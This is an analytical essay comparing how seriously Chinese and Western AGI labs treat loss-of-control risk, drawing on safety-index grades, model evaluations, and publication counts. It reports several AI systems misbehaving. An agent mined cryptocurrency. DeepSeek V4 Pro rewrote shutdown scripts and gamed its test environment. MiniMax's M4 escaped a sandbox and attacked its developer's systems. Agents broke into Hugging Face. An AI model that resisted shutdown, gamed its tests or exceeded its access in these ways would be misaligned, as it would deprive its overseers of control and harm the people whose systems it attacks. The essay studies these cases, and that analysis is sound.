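| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

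The overall grade is a poor measure of concern about loss of control, because existential safety makes up only a sixth of it. Zhipu and Alibaba earned their best grade, a C-minus, for current harms, which depends heavily on how models perform in public safety tests. Meta got a D-minus there and xAI an F. A company can therefore raise its overall grade by doing well on those tests, even if it has no plan for AGI.

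The existential safety grades are more relevant, but they make the companies' plans look more different than they are. The Future of Life Institute found that no company, Western or Chinese, had published an explicit strategy for keeping AGI under control or a numerical estimate of how likely its controls were to fail. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers, which doesn't show that their own AGI would be safer. Several reviewers still described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement" and risking an irreversible loss of control.

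The companies' scores differ more by history than by country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose founders worried about AGI from the start, average 2.32. The other three Western companies average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese companies' 0.74. This fits the hypothesis that a lab's founding motive matters, although xAI is an exception, because Musk had warned about AI for years before founding it. The three top-scoring companies also had some of the strongest models, so they may simply have had more reason to worry.

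The Chinese companies' grades have changed little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37, both F grades. Both companies rose to a D that December, when the institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) noted that Zhipu had shared more about how it assessed risk. Both fell in 2026, but the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that either company had become less careful.

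### What the companies' leaders have said

The Future of Life Institute also gives its reviewers a summary of what each company and its leaders have said about catastrophic risk. In the most surprising entry, the institute reports that Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it can be developed safely. The institute organised the statement, so its account of who signed is probably reliable.

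Zhang's signature is better evidence of concern than anything in Zhipu's official documents. The top level of Zhipu's roadmap is AI that surpasses people, so he endorsed a ban on something his company hopes to build. He signed about three months before Zhipu's shares began trading, so if its prospectus omits loss of control, that may reflect its lawyers' habits more than his opinion. But he gave up less by signing than it might seem, since a general ban would also stop Zhipu's rivals, and Zhipu may think superintelligence is a long way off.

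The institute adds that Zhang and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems. Zhipu's corporate communications don't discuss extreme risks, though one would expect them to if the company raised the subject mainly to look responsible.

The entry for DeepSeek says its leaders don't discuss extreme risks, though its researchers and policy staff had begun to engage a little more. It cites Chen Deli's warning about jobs and social order, a September 2025 talk on ethical guardrails by the company's head of AI governance, and a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. If Reuters is right, Liang Wenfeng's silence in the press is very weak evidence of what he thinks, but the restriction doesn't explain why he left the subject out of a private meeting with investors.

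For Alibaba, the Future of Life Institute records only that the company and its leaders rarely discuss the subject in public. The entry omits Lin Junyang's remark in January 2026, while he was still Qwen's technical lead, that he was very worried about AI acting by itself. One remark in a panel discussion would hardly have changed the grade, but the omission suggests the institute can miss things Chinese researchers say to Chinese audiences.

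The Western entries show why statements need checking against actions. Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics". Both companies got an F for existential safety.

### How far to trust the grades

A Chinese company can do sensible safety work and still score badly, because many of the indicators reward Western kinds of disclosure. Companies gain credit for reporting to a G7 scheme, signing the European Union's code of practice, publishing a whistleblowing policy and having a legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, such as Anthropic's trust. Chinese law has no comparable system for protecting AI whistleblowers, and a company in Hangzhou has little reason to report to the G7. Two of the ten indicators for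 information sharing measure whether a company has answered the institute's own survey and endorsed its statement on superintelligence.

The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules. Disclosure also can't explain all the low grades. DeepSeek got a D-minus for current harms, where its models' test results counted heavily. Mistral finished last although it is based in the European Union.

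A more general problem is that the scores depend on the reviewers' discretion, so Zhipu's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba is meaningless. Reviewers decided how much each indicator mattered, and not all of them graded every area. They also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek and Zhipu, while others counted the absence of reported retaliation in the companies' favour. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers agreed on a D-minus or were widely split.

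Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Some reviewers share its outlook. David Krueger, for example, initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. These views probably lower every company's grade more than they change the ranking.

Only three of the six Chinese AGI labs are in the index. Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun have no grade because the institute chose companies mainly from a public ranking of models in April 2026. It made an exception to keep DeepSeek, which was no longer in the top ten. DeepSeek's grade is out of date. It got an F for safety frameworks because it had none, but in December it published a policy that covers loss of control.

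### Testing the models directly

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which relies on tests of models instead of company documents. It covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The platform rates a model in three steps:

1. Capability tests measure how much the model knows or can do that would be dangerous, such as exploiting software flaws or troubleshooting a biological experiment.
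2. Safety tests measure how well the model behaves, for example whether it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly.
3. A risk index combines the results. The most worrying models are those with high capability and low safety.

A lab can therefore lower the risk from its models either by making them less capable of doing dangerous things, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or by making them safer.

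The platform's first report covered the year to the third quarter of 2025. According to Concordia AI's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest risk index rose 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The trend differed between model families.

| Models | Developer | Change in risk over the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | Consistently low in all four areas |
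| Claude | Anthropic | Consistently low in all four areas |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Rose, then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Rose, then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Rose, then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry |
| Grok | xAI | Rose sharply for loss of control |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | Rose steeply for biology |

Concordia AI didn't report a similar fall in loss-of-control risk for the three Chinese AGI labs in the table. Those labs improved in areas where the main danger is a person misusing the model. By May 2026 the same split was the headline result for the whole platform, which includes Western models. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

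One likely reason is that misuse is easier to work on. A developer can write thousands of dangerous questions, train a model to refuse them and count the refusals. Regulators and journalists can repeat the test. It is much harder to arrange a realistic situation in which a model might deceive its overseers, especially if the model detects the test.

In its first report, Concordia AI treated honesty as an early warning sign, because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on MASK, an honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. But a high honesty score doesn't guarantee obedience, since a model could disable a shutdown script to finish its work and then truthfully report having done so.

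Concordia AI introduced a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Models became much more capable during the year, but such a large rise just after a new version may also be partly due to changes in the tests.

In November 2026, Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison. With its guardrails on, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models. The guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model also tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving problems as intended. It seldom found an actual shortcut, but similar behaviour by Kimi K3 had caused alarm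 in August.

Concordia AI has working relationships with some of the labs it rates. DeepSeek paid for the November assessment, and Zhipu's staff helped Concordia AI write a risk framework the same month. If Concordia AI hopes for more such work, it has a reason to soften its criticism. The terms of the DeepSeek contract reduce that risk, and the published finding that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts was unfavorable.

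### What the state's evaluator tests for

In July 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable, but didn't name most of them in its results. At least five of Alibaba's models must have been rated medium or high risk, since Zhipu and DeepSeek had only six models in the test. The totals don't show how Zhipu or DeepSeek did.

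The tests mainly covered faulty code and misuse. Concordia AI reported that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of the time when asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. These are serious weaknesses, but they don't show whether a coding agent would stay within its permissions when nobody was attacking it.

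CAICT explained its priorities in a 58-page report that November. It ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology.

| Priority | What puts a risk there | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
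| Medium to low | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology | Loss of control of AGI, or AGI becoming self-aware |
| Low | Limited in reach, or still at an experimental stage | AI in emerging fields |

This order is defensible, because an agency with limited staff can do more about a leaking chatbot than about a machine that doesn't exist yet, and CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. But the method probably counts the same fact twice, since loss of control of AGI is unlikely soon mainly because the technology is immature. Severity should also carry more weight when the harm would be permanent, since a company can repair its system after a data leak but people might never regain control of an AGI.

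The case for waiting has weakened since CAICT published its ranking. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that September the standards committee TC260 wrote that current models were already evading controls. Official testing still seems to concentrate on more familiar problems. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led project as addressing concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. CAICT's 2026 programme included tests of smartphone safety and of how independently AI can write code. The coding tests could be useful for judging control.

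CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A Chinese lab that prepares carefully for official tests may therefore learn little about whether its models would resist shutdown.

### How much the labs publish

The Chinese labs rarely publish safety test results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including all six AGI labs, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 models, nine of which had a result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

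The percentage makes the labs look somewhat worse than they are, because companies often release many sizes and versions of a model and may test only the main one. They may also test in private. But results published after launch are little help to someone deciding whether to install the model on the first day, and nine out of 857 is very few, however they are counted.

Safety research is similarly scarce. The Future of Life Institute counts company publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse. These publications include work on understanding a model's internal reasoning, supervising systems more capable than people, and testing for dangerous abilities. The institute excludes papers on hallucinations, research that mainly improves capability, and the descriptions companies publish with their models.

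| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhipu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alibaba accounts for four of the 127 publications, or about 3%, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 90%. The zeros slightly understate the work done. The institute started from a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks Western labs, and added the Chinese companies through its own research, so it may have missed some Chinese work. The rule also excludes useful material in papers on other subjects, such as the safety evaluation that DeepSeek added to its R1 paper. DeepSeek's account of agents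 cheating in training and Zhipu's contribution to a risk framework appeared after the count ended. Even with all of these included, DeepSeek and Zhipu would be far behind OpenAI.

China as a whole produces much more safety research than its AGI labs do. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and that the research groups are concentrated at universities. The April total was 14 times what Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu together published in nearly three and a half years. Concordia AI and the institute may not count the same kinds of papers, but that can't explain such a large difference.

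The shortage of lab papers is therefore hard to explain by a lack of Chinese researchers who care about the subject. A lab could hire some of them or fund their work, but the Future of Life Institute found no safety grants or mentoring programmes for outsiders at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu. All three help by releasing model weights, and DeepSeek also releases copies of its models saved partway through training. University researchers can use these to study how a model behaves and how its behaviour develops. But they can't see the logs of what an agent did on a company's servers, and Alibaba's researchers used such logs to discover that their agent was mining cryptocurrency.

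## Does expecting AGI go with taking catastrophic risk seriously?

Nearly every lab in the table below is committed to AGI, but they differ widely in what they do about loss of control. The table includes four Western companies for contrast, because their founders had very different attitudes to AGI. "None known" means there is no public record, so a lab may have done more in private.

| Organisation | AGI commitment | Leaders on loss of control | Pledges | Research on control | Tests for dangerous abilities | Costliest safety step |
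|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Strong | Founder silent; company policy covers it | AIIA | Account of agents cheating in training | Paid for an outside assessment | Agreed to withhold some weights |
| Zhipu | Strong | Chief executive backed a ban on superintelligence until it is safe | Seoul, AIIA | Helped write a risk framework | In-house, results unpublished | Delayed weights by two weeks |
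| Moonshot AI | Strong | None known | None | Small measures against reward hacking | Hacking | Removed hacking material from training |
| MiniMax | Strong | Warning in its listing document | Seoul, AIIA | None known | Hacking | Restricted some of M4's abilities |
| StepFun | Strong | Co-founder signed a warning | None | None known | None known | None known |
| Alibaba | Strong, with superintelligence as the goal | Chief executive optimistic; former Qwen leader worried | AIIA | Account of an agent that broke its limits | Some tests for misalignment | Reported limits on misuse |
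| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Strong, as a research goal | Director often warns that safety lags | None | Extensive | Two rounds, on other developers' models | None known |
| Anthropic | Strong | Frequent warnings | Seoul | 46 papers | Yes, with added safeguards | Delayed training its next model |
| OpenAI | Strong | Repeated warnings | Seoul | 28 papers | Yes, with added safeguards | Paused some training |
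| xAI | Strong | Founder warns of extinction | Seoul | No papers counted | Covered in its framework | None known |
| Mistral | Chief executive rejects the idea | Calls warnings a distraction | Seoul | No papers counted | None known | None known |

MiniMax took its step only in December 2026, when it launched M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model, and left some abilities out of the public version. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, relays the company's account that M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. By the same account, M4 also combined several software flaws to escape a sandbox, gain extra privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its defences. Ma doesn't say whether MiniMax had told the model to try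 these attacks. If it had, this was ordinary security testing; otherwise, the episode resembles that of the Alibaba-affiliated agent that mined cryptocurrency, though M4 was much more capable.

### What eleven cases can show

Commitment to AGI is not enough to make a lab work on controlling it. Alibaba has the most ambitious goal of the Chinese companies but has made one of the smallest known sacrifices for safety. xAI is as committed to AGI as Anthropic but has almost none of Anthropic's record on safety. The labs' sacrifices also differ in type. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax acted mainly against misuse, and DeepSeek's conditions apply to releasing a model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed training itself.

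It is much harder to tell whether believing in AGI makes concern more likely. A correlation requires variation in both, and only Mistral's leader rejects AGI. The evidence would be strongest if Mistral were also the only one of the table's eleven organisations to ignore loss of control. But if chance alone decided which organisation ignored it, it would be Mistral one time in eleven, or about 9% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they rule out chance, so no arrangement of these cases could meet the usual standard.

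The cases aren't independent, because the Chinese labs share regulators, investors and a shortage of chips, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. The comparison includes the six Chinese companies because they say they want AGI, so it leaves out Chinese developers that don't.

Changes within one lab are more informative. Liang Wenfeng was already committed to AGI in 2023, but DeepSeek did not publish its rules on loss of control until more than three years later. Unless he now expects AGI much sooner, something other than his belief in AGI must have changed.

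The labs may also mean different things by AGI. Alvin Graylin reports, in the Asia Society collection he and colleagues published in August 2026, that Chinese labs generally mean AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Someone who expects AI of that kind has less to fear than someone who expects AI smarter than humanity. This could partly explain the calm at other labs, but not at Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects a singularity.

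### Founding motive

Anthropic fits this explanation best. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and it has published more safety research than any other company the Future of Life Institute counted. xAI fits worst, because Musk's fear of AI has produced few visible results there. A founder's fear seems to have little effect unless the founder also hires people to work on the problem.

None of the six Chinese labs is known to have begun with fear of AGI, yet they have come to differ, which suggests that founding motive isn't decisive. DeepSeek has now paid for independent tests and published conditions for withholding a model, while StepFun has done nothing comparable in public. Founding motive may explain why some American labs started work on control so early, but it can't explain why DeepSeek acted in 2026.

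### Safety as legal compliance

Graylin talked to people from China's AI industry, and others close to its regulators, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Those close to regulators described safety as security and control of information. Labs followed the government's rules, which they already found burdensome, and mostly did not prioritize loss of control. Even the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons received comparatively little attention. Graylin concluded that the United States would make more progress with China by proposing joint work against malicious users than by raising loss of control.

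These conversations are valuable because people may be franker in private than on stage. But Graylin doesn't name his contacts or say how many worked at AGI labs, and some of them wanted Washington to lift its sanctions. They may also have left things out or not known them. Lab leaders told him they felt no government pressure to close their models, in the same month that Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering export limits on advanced models. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote for the same collection, saw a major change in Chinese thinking about safety. His examples came mostly from research institutes and standards bodies, so both men could be right.

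Chinese law gives companies a reason to think this way. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article, contrasts it with California law, which requires companies to plan for AI that might exceed human control. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the Times that Chinese rules focus more on information control and data protection. A company that did only what Chinese law required would therefore build content filters but not prepare for loss of control.

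The compliance explanation fits Zhipu best. Zhipu warned investors about the burden of obeying at least six sets of AI rules, including a duty to stop illegal information from spreading, but not about losing control of a model. The explanation fits Moonshot worst, because Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training without any known rule requiring it to. MiniMax's restrictions on M4 are harder to classify. The company will offer the abilities missing from M4 to a limited number of approved Chinese research institutions, which would suit a business preparing for the export limits on hacking tools that Beijing proposed in October.

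### The political cost of alarm

Chinese officials and state media reacted angrily when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September 2026. China's Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The ministry was responding to a warning about the dangers of Chinese-made AI, not to a warning that AI in general might escape control.

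The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Its *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as saying that his measures could "widen America's lead significantly". A few days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accused Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of trying to protect their market position, and pointed out that their companies were still adding computing power and launching models.

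Loss of control was still an acceptable subject. The editorial itself warned that shutting China out would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development". In December, the same newspaper published an article by Ma, who presents the restrictions at MiniMax and DeepSeek as responsible behaviour and criticises Amodei a few paragraphs later. A Chinese founder would therefore take a real risk by endorsing an American call to slow down, but a much smaller one by testing models for dangerous behaviour or publishing a safety policy.

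DeepSeek fits this explanation best, since Beijing reportedly told it to get approval before talking to the media, and it has expressed its concern in technical papers and a policy instead of interviews. Zhipu fits it worst, because its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an American group's call to ban superintelligence until it is safe and is not known to have been punished. But Zhang signed almost a year before the row over Amodei, when doing so was probably safer.

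The row also can't explain silence in earlier years. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that prominent people in China avoid contradicting the party but have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership hasn't settled on a view. AGI was such a subject for most of these labs' existence.

### Distance from the frontier

Huawei's Eric Xu expected Chinese developers to become more cautious as their models improved, and MiniMax is the best example. In November its founder, Yan Junjie, promised to keep MiniMax's models open until the company achieved AGI. By early December, after seeing what M4 could do, the company had withheld part of it. Anthropic fits this pattern worst, because its founders were already worried in 2021, when they had no leading model of their own.

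A history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment finds a similar pattern among officials, who tend to loosen rules when they think China is behind and tighten them when they feel strong. After ChatGPT appeared, for example, regulators softened a draft rule that would have required AI developers to ensure that their training data and their models' answers were true and accurate. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar, summed up the mood in the title of an analysis, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". If the pattern continues, Chinese labs will face stricter rules as they catch up. But earlier rounds of tightening mostly concerned information and ideology, so new rules might do little to prevent loss of control.

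### Scarce chips and staff

Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, because labs with too little computing power test less thoroughly. The restrictions do hamper Chinese labs. According to Graylin, the labs still depend largely on advanced foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad, and their engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to Chinese chips. But a lab with more chips might use them to train a larger model rather than to improve safety.

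StepFun fits this explanation best, but mainly because too little is known about its finances and staff to contradict it. Alibaba fits worst, because it has far more money than the others and still leaves large gaps.

Some of the missing work also takes few resources. Fangcun AI ran its shutdown tests using only DeepSeek's public service. Developers can also read their own training logs, many of which they already store. A chip shortage is therefore a weaker excuse for skipping shutdown tests than for skipping ambitious alignment research.

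### Faith in open release

Some labs may seem unconcerned because they believe openness is a safety measure, since more people can inspect an open model and no single company can control the technology. Because of Yan's promise, MiniMax fit this explanation best until December, when it withheld part of M4. But even in November, Yan argued that openness prevents monopoly, not that it prevents loss of control.

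DeepSeek fits worst, because it still believes in open weights but doesn't assume that releasing them is safe. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a documented safety margin, which the company wouldn't need if it thought openness made models safe.

### A different vocabulary

Western analysts may also be listening for the wrong words. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that they underestimate Chinese work on self-improving AI for this reason. The leading American labs mostly expect to reach AGI by having AI write code and do research for its successors. Many Chinese researchers have in mind a loop that runs through the physical world:

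1. A model learns from text, images and other data.
2. It predicts what will happen if it acts.
3. It acts through a robot or other equipment.
4. It learns from the result and tries again.

Zhang Peng describes this as building a brain and then giving it hands and feet. Zilan Qian, who wrote the article, thinks China's shortage of chips and huge manufacturing industry have encouraged the idea.

Some Chinese groups do what Americans would call recursive self-improvement but don't use the term. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, built a system that feeds records of agents' work back into training, and reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian doesn't accuse either of hiding its ambitions, since automating software work is useful whatever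 a developer believes about AGI.

Her argument is about what labs build. If it extends to safety, labs may also be working on loss of control under other names. DeepSeek's September paper fits this idea best, because it treats misbehaving agents as an engineering problem. Alibaba fits it worst, because Wu talks about superintelligence and recursive self-improvement in much the same terms as American executives but without their warnings.

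Different terminology can also hide a lack of concern. An engineer who sees self-improvement as ordinary automation has less reason to ask what happens if people can no longer follow the process.

Several of these explanations don't apply to Alibaba, which has the money, the advanced models and the vocabulary. Better explanations are that it treats safety as compliance, that Wu is optimistic, and that his predictions help to sell cloud computing.

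### Xiao Qian's more favourable view

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks Chinese lab leaders are moving closer to their Western counterparts. On 3 September, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Liang and Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie had recently discussed AGI in public, "emphasizing long-term development, safety evaluation, and responsible deployment". She doesn't quote them or say where they spoke.

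Liang's best-known recent remarks on AGI, which were leaked from a meeting with investors, support only the part of Xiao's claim about long-term development. He set no safety conditions, and he wasn't speaking in public. The September paper he co-authored isn't about AGI. DeepSeek's December policy would have been excellent evidence for Xiao's claim, but it appeared three months after she made it.

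The claim is more plausible for Tang, because the Future of Life Institute had already recorded that he acknowledged existential risks. But his more widely reported statements from 2026 are about new models and a new research laboratory, so "emphasizing" may be too strong a word even for him.

Xiao may know of remarks that received little coverage, particularly from Tang, her colleague at Tsinghua. She also had reason to stress agreement, because she was arguing for the success of US-China talks on AI. On the public evidence, she was probably right that Tang takes the subject seriously, but it was probably too early to say the same of Liang.

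Even if she was right about both men, a lab can evaluate safety and deploy models responsibly without addressing loss of control. It could test a model for hacking and restrict who uses it, but never check whether it resists shutdown. Graylin heard in July that most labs had other priorities. Xiao's claim doesn't contradict him, because it is about what two leaders say.

### Unconcerned, silent or worried about something else

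A Chinese lab leader who never mentions loss of control may be unconcerned, may be concerned but keep quiet, or may worry about other dangers. People who say that these leaders don't worry about AGI often conflate the three, but we need other evidence to tell which is true.

| If a leader is... | One would expect... | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned | No mention of the danger even when discussing how AI will surpass people, and few precautions against it | Eddie Wu, Alibaba |
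| Concerned but mostly silent | More done in private than said in public | Zhang Peng, Zhipu |
| Concerned about other risks | Warnings and sacrifices aimed at misuse, unemployment or monopoly | Yan Junjie, MiniMax |

A lab's private behaviour is the best evidence of whether its silence about catastrophic risk reflects indifference. Zhipu has an unpublished plan for controlling AGI, and its leader, Zhang, signed the superintelligence statement. Both suggest that he is more worried than the company's announcements indicate.

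DeepSeek also ran risk tests in 2025 that it did not disclose. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* links this secrecy to Beijing's caution about information on AI risks. Liang's silence at the investor meeting, however, suggests less concern. DeepSeek's staff may have worried about loss of control before its founder did.

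Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026 and the new official framework in September made it safer to discuss loss of control. If lab leaders had been worried but afraid to speak, they should have said more soon afterwards. DeepSeek did, and Zhipu's staff helped to write a risk framework. But companies that merely follow the government would have done the same, so it matters whether they went further than the government asked. DeepSeek did so when it hired Concordia AI and gave up any right to veto the findings. Obedience doesn't easily explain that decision, though DeepSeek may still have been trying to win foreign customers' trust.

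There is more evidence that lab leaders worry about risks other than loss of control. Chen Deli of DeepSeek warned about unemployment, Yan fears monopoly, and three of the labs made sacrifices mainly out of concern about hacking. In an earlier public document, DeepSeek described itself as "dedicated to exploring AGI" and said it wanted to reduce the risks of people misusing its models. Chow, in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, highlighted the dangers of "hallucination" and "abuse". So DeepSeek combined a commitment to AGI with concern about more ordinary problems before it said much about loss of control.

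The people around these companies have had similar priorities. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks over the coming decade. In early 2024 they ranked jobs sixth. Two years later jobs came second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other risks, which included catastrophe. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and the participants weren't lab founders. But they inform regulation and company policy, so their views probably affect which dangers a founder hears about most.

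The evidence doesn't distinguish between the three claims for Moonshot's Yang Zhilin or StepFun's Jiang Daxin. Yang acted against misuse, which shows that he is concerned about misuse but not what he thinks about loss of control. Jiang's co-founder signed a warning about AI escaping human control, but we don't know whether Jiang agrees with it. Knowing what their companies do with their own training logs would help settle the question. For example, if Moonshot published how often its agents try to leave their sandboxes and what it does when they succeed, that would be better evidence than another interview about AGI.
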